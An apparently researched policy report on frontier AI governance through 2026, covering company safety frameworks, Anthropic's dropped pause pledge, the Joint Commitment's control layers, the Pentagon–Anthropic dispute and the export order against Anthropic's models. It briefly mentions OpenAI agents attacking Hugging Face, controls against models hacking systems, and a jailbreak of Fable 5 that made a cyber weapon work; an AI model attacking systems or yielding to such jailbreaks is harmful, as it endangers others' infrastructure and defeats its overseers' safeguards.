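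More companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. METR, a research organisation that had popularised the idea of such policies, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About a month after the deadline, the list included published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then, so at most 12 had met the deadline. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, and one of those ten, xAI, had published only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

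The total did not grow during the rest of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). At the start of 2026, 60% of the Seoul signatories had fulfilled the only commitment that had a deadline, and the rest had faced no formal penalty.

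Some of the 12 would have published a framework anyway. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that all three came before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from them. A fourth company, Magic, published its policy in July 2024 but was not yet on the list of signatories that September. These four companies had already published policies when they promised governments they would. However, Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of Bletchley, so official encouragement may have contributed even to the early ones.

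That leaves Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, where the promise is more likely to have made a difference. The timing supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that more than half of the frameworks were announced in 2025, and METR's list already had 12 names by mid-March. Most of the frameworks therefore came out within weeks of the Paris summit. The companies may also have had the EU's AI Act in mind, because its duties for makers of general-purpose models were due to start that August, but the Act can't easily explain why so many published in the same few weeks of early 2025. I think the summit deadline at least brought these frameworks forward.

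Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the wording was often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

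The most recent tracker, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), measures general safety practice rather than these specific promises. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral, received failing grades, as did DeepSeek. A company can publish a framework, as xAI did, and still do badly when reviewers look at its wider conduct.

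### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that promises to follow its own safety policy can also rewrite that policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It removed that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

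Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued at full speed. The company wrote that it had hoped policies like its own would encourage governments to act, but that federal action on safety had been slow. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

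Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the reporting but worried about the loss of fixed triggers. He said danger could grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web.

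Kaplan's argument is serious, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals soon build the same thing. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors are unwilling to do the same. OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies now make some of their precautions depend on what others do. This is reasonable for a company facing competition, and it is also an argument for a rule that binds all competitors at once.

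Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is arguable. Signatories had committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But the same text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did. Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of competition and slow lawmaking. The Pentagon was pressing the company over military uses in the same weeks, but that dispute concerned usage restrictions, not the pause.

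### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one. The signing followed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and calls from several developers to slow frontier development.

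The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The document had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists most of those dates.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
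|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
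| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. In the first layer, the areas to monitor are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

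The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the agreement was "a start". The signed document leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

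The agreement left companies to decide what counts as a "robust" control, and opinions differed on its value. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

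The agreement improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by requiring someone outside each company to check whether its controls work. But it requires less of some signatories than it appears to. OpenAI already had the safety committee that its memorandum with California requires, so it may need to change little to meet the fourth layer. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, who will at first have no common standard to apply. The industry might supply one. A day before the signing, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reported plans for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers on behalf of their own industry.

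Officials have followed up more actively than they did in 2023. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has not said what it would do to a company that failed to report.

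The December dates are the first firm sign of implementation, and they make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. But they mostly cover setup. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that there is no date for finishing an audit. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

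Companies are making new promises before anyone can test the earlier ones. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

Outsiders may find the Joint Commitment as hard to assess as the promises of 2023. Under its four layers, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none requires the company to publish the findings. If the findings stay private, a researcher who repeats Wang and colleagues' study in 2027 could confirm that six companies had hired auditors, but could not tell whether the controls had worked.

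## What happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic over military uses?

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up restrictions it had already placed on military customers, whereas in the voluntary commitments of 2023 to 2026, AI companies promised governments that they would restrain themselves. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, and it lost its classified military work. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted contracts that allow lawful use in general. Anthropic challenged the government's penalties under two laws. By December 2026 it had won one case and lost the other, and a request for a rehearing was pending.

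### From Project Maven to "any lawful use"

Technology companies had turned down military work before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google was one of the contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and some resigned. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued working on Maven, and the Pentagon did not try to punish Google.

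Developers later loosened their rules. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. These changes came well before the Pentagon's demands of 2026, so business interests and worry about China probably explain more of them than official pressure does.

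Anthropic accepted military work but set limits on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's relationship with the Pentagon, including Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

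*US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. The Pentagon therefore depended most on a supplier whose terms it disliked.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email from December to March.

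In the emails, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. For example, American agencies can buy a good deal of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. A use can therefore be lawful even if most people would call it mass surveillance.

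Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He took this to mean that Anthropic claimed the power to approve military operations. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unofficial report on the later appeal ruling. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

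On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

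These threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it. Both make sense as ways to make it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

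The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk.

The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the penalties combined would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract that led to the dispute, which was worth up to $200 million.

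### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, *Judge*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI published extracts from the contract and amended it within days, after critics said its limits on surveillance were weak. Altman conceded the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. The terms Google and xAI accepted are known mainly from press reports, so comparisons with their deals are less certain.

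| Developer | Permitted use | Limits | Developer's continuing role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer, which the Pentagon rejected) | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | No technical control after delivery |
| OpenAI (February 2026, amended in March) | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and cleared staff |
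| Google (reported in April 2026) | Any lawful government purpose | A statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations; helps adjust safety filters on request |
| xAI (reported in February 2026) | All lawful uses | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI said that its contract protected the same principles that Anthropic had defended. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The weapons clause partly supports him, because it applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning such weapons. The department can also rewrite that policy. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the rules as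 they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits.

OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use, so its two limits were only written terms. OpenAI kept the right to run its own safeguards and to have employees with security clearances involved. If those safeguards work, which nobody outside the classified systems can check, OpenAI could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed.

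### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders who rely on a model also need to know that it will work, and they can't easily plan around how a supplier might interpret its own terms. If the armed forces used several suppliers, they might have to follow several private codes of conduct at once.

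Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses after its product has become critical to a mission. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the disputed uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons operating without human involvement.

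Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but its claim was about its own product. A manufacturer can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks is unsafe, and can explain why in public. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

If the department did not want these uses, as Parnell said, a ban on them would have restricted it little. But officials could reasonably reply that the dispute was about who interprets the ban. Terms such as "mass surveillance" have no settled definition, and a disagreement over their meaning could arise in the middle of an operation. The word "lawful" is also open to interpretation, and the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, often in secret.

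The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to insist on its clause and to stop buying from a company that refuses. Lin accepted that the department was free to do both. The argument is a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order against unrelated business and stopped defending it.

### When does persuasion become coercion?

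A buyer that asks for a contract term and threatens to go elsewhere is bargaining. Hegseth went further by threatening penalties far beyond the contract. American law on jawboning addresses this difference, although most of the leading cases concern officials who pressed one private party to silence another.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and mentioned that the police also received the lists. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what it had done about them. The commission argued that it only gave advice, but the Supreme Court looked at how the notices worked in practice and found a system of informal censorship.

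The Court restated the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Officials may criticise an opinion forcefully and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress it. No single factor, such as the official's authority or tone, decides whether an official has crossed that line. Winning on this point does not guarantee a remedy. In 2025 an appeals court held that the New York regulator was immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

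*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows why many complaints about government pressure fail before a court rules on coercion. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. It did not decide whether the pressure was coercive. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started doing so before much of the contact with officials, so the users could not show which removals the government had caused. Because they wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that officials would probably cause new removals soon. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that at least one user had shown enough to establish standing and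 warning that officials could now get away with coercion if they were subtle.

Anthropic was in a strong position to sue because it was itself the target, and the president and the defence secretary had announced the penalties and their reasons in writing. People who fear surveillance through another company's model would find it much harder. They would have to show that they were likely to be monitored, and that the developer had loosened its terms because of official pressure rather than to win the contract. A company that gives in quietly is unlikely to complain. The law therefore works best when officials openly threaten a company that resists, and poorly when the company gives in.

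### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
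| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. She reasoned that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

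The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April three judges declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but saw no proof that the case had chilled its speech. The judges agreed to decide quickly and heard arguments on 19 May.

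In her 59-page final decision of 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Her main evidence was the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had said in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile in the press. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. She also declined to apply the looser test courts use when the government disciplines its own contractors, because a ban across the economy is an exercise of state power, not a purchasing decision.

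The government's security case had also weakened during the litigation. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. A week later Michael cited only the risk from future versions. Lin concluded that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional authority.

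In September, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement was legally correct, even though it seemed to defy Lin's ruling, because her decision did not cover section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit can review.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

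The majority read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law to cover any skilful control of a product, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's explanation that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of access to installed models did not help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The majority also held that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions on AI regulation.

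Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, as the words around "manipulate" suggest, and not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, agreed, saying the decision turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool.

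The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were reacting to its refusal of a contract clause. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the social media posts and the ban on unrelated business, where the wish to punish was most obvious. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which is more naturally explained by Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms.

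On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its judges. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was free of the designation under section 3252 but still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713.

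### What did the pressure change?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions under the pressure but lost business with the Pentagon. It had conceded most of its other restrictions in negotiation, and it conceded nothing more in response to the threats in February. By 10 September, 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The department expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

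Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, the company's new model with strong cyber capabilities, and Amodei discussed further cooperation at the White House. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June was a separate action. The government cited Anthropic's continued revenue growth as proof that the designation had done little harm, but Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the penalties since March. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out if the full boycott had lasted a year.

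The effect on rivals is harder to isolate, but the ultimatum probably affected the details of OpenAI's and Google's contracts more than their willingness to sign. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the designation, and OpenAI and Google had been relaxing their military rules since 2024. But Altman had told OpenAI's staff in February that he shared Anthropic's two limits, so OpenAI might well have taken stricter wording if the Pentagon had offered it. The ultimatum removed that option by showing what happened to a company that insisted on such limits.

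Employees had less influence than in 2018, when Google's workers were able to end its part in Maven because the company had little military business to lose and faced no penalty for leaving. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit while their employers supplied the Pentagon. At least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that wants to add a restriction has to consider the designation as well as the lost contract.

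The clearest change is in standard contract terms. Hegseth's January memorandum turned "any lawful use" from a demand on one company into a condition for every company that sells AI to the department. In March the General Services Administration proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies, which would give the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. Such clauses work much like regulation for companies that want federal business, although Congress has not voted on them. They restrict suppliers and leave the government free to do whatever existing law allows. Hegseth or a successor could withdraw the memorandum as easily as he issued it. The bills on military AI that followed the dispute would instead write limits on the government into law.

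## How did voluntary review of new AI models come to resemble licensing?

A developer can avoid the Pentagon's contract terms by not selling to the Pentagon, but it can't so easily avoid a government that wants to examine a powerful model before its public release. Until June 2026, US officials examined models only by agreement with the companies. On 2 June President Trump set up a voluntary review by executive order, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market. Critics on the left and the right have since called the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government approval although no law requires it.

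### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and is not a regulator. Its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

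The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because evaluators can't measure how well a model writes attack code if it refuses to write any. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems.

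CAISI has little power over what a company does with the results. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary and mentions no power to demand a model, set a pass mark or delay a launch. But evaluators come from across the government, so the findings can reach officials who do have powers over the company.

### Mythos and the cancelled order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that finds complicated flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model can also work out how to exploit these flaws, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs, and Anthropic says it has found thousands of them. Who gets such a model first matters a good deal, because defenders who find a flaw early can repair it before attackers use it to break in. According to an analysis on Mondaq, Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, are the reason an administration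 hostile to AI regulation began to want some oversight.

The White House drafted an executive order and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

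Frazier and Rozenshtein, working from a leaked draft, thought the order was about as mild as a federal measure on frontier AI could be. Some of Trump's allies wanted a much stricter one. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Officials kept working on the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a government list of records that includes a draft order dated 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 nine days later. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had weighed the costs of a 90-day review, but the signed order allows a review of up to 30 days.

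### What Executive Order 14409 asks developers to do

The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to build a procedure with four steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
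3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets.
4. The developer and officials choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure and other systems.

The 30 days run up to the date when trusted partners receive the model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait longer than a month.

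A developer also can't work out in advance whether its model is covered, because the order relies on a classified test that the developer can't run. It has to ask, and the answer comes from the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Latham & Watkins compare the order with state laws in California and New York, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure a company can calculate for itself.

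Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause restricts only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including the power to control exports. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that found the review unfair or slow could leave it but could not use the order to challenge it.

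### The export order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that monitors abuses of executive power. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

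The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a rule. The bureau had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

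The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not say which military intelligence use the models made possible. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

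The harder legal question is whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought the law did not already cover it.

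Commerce could answer that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about this practice, called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. He considers the authority plausible, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The company Legion LegalTech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

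Officials acted because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. An official similarly told Axios that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause" and failed, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

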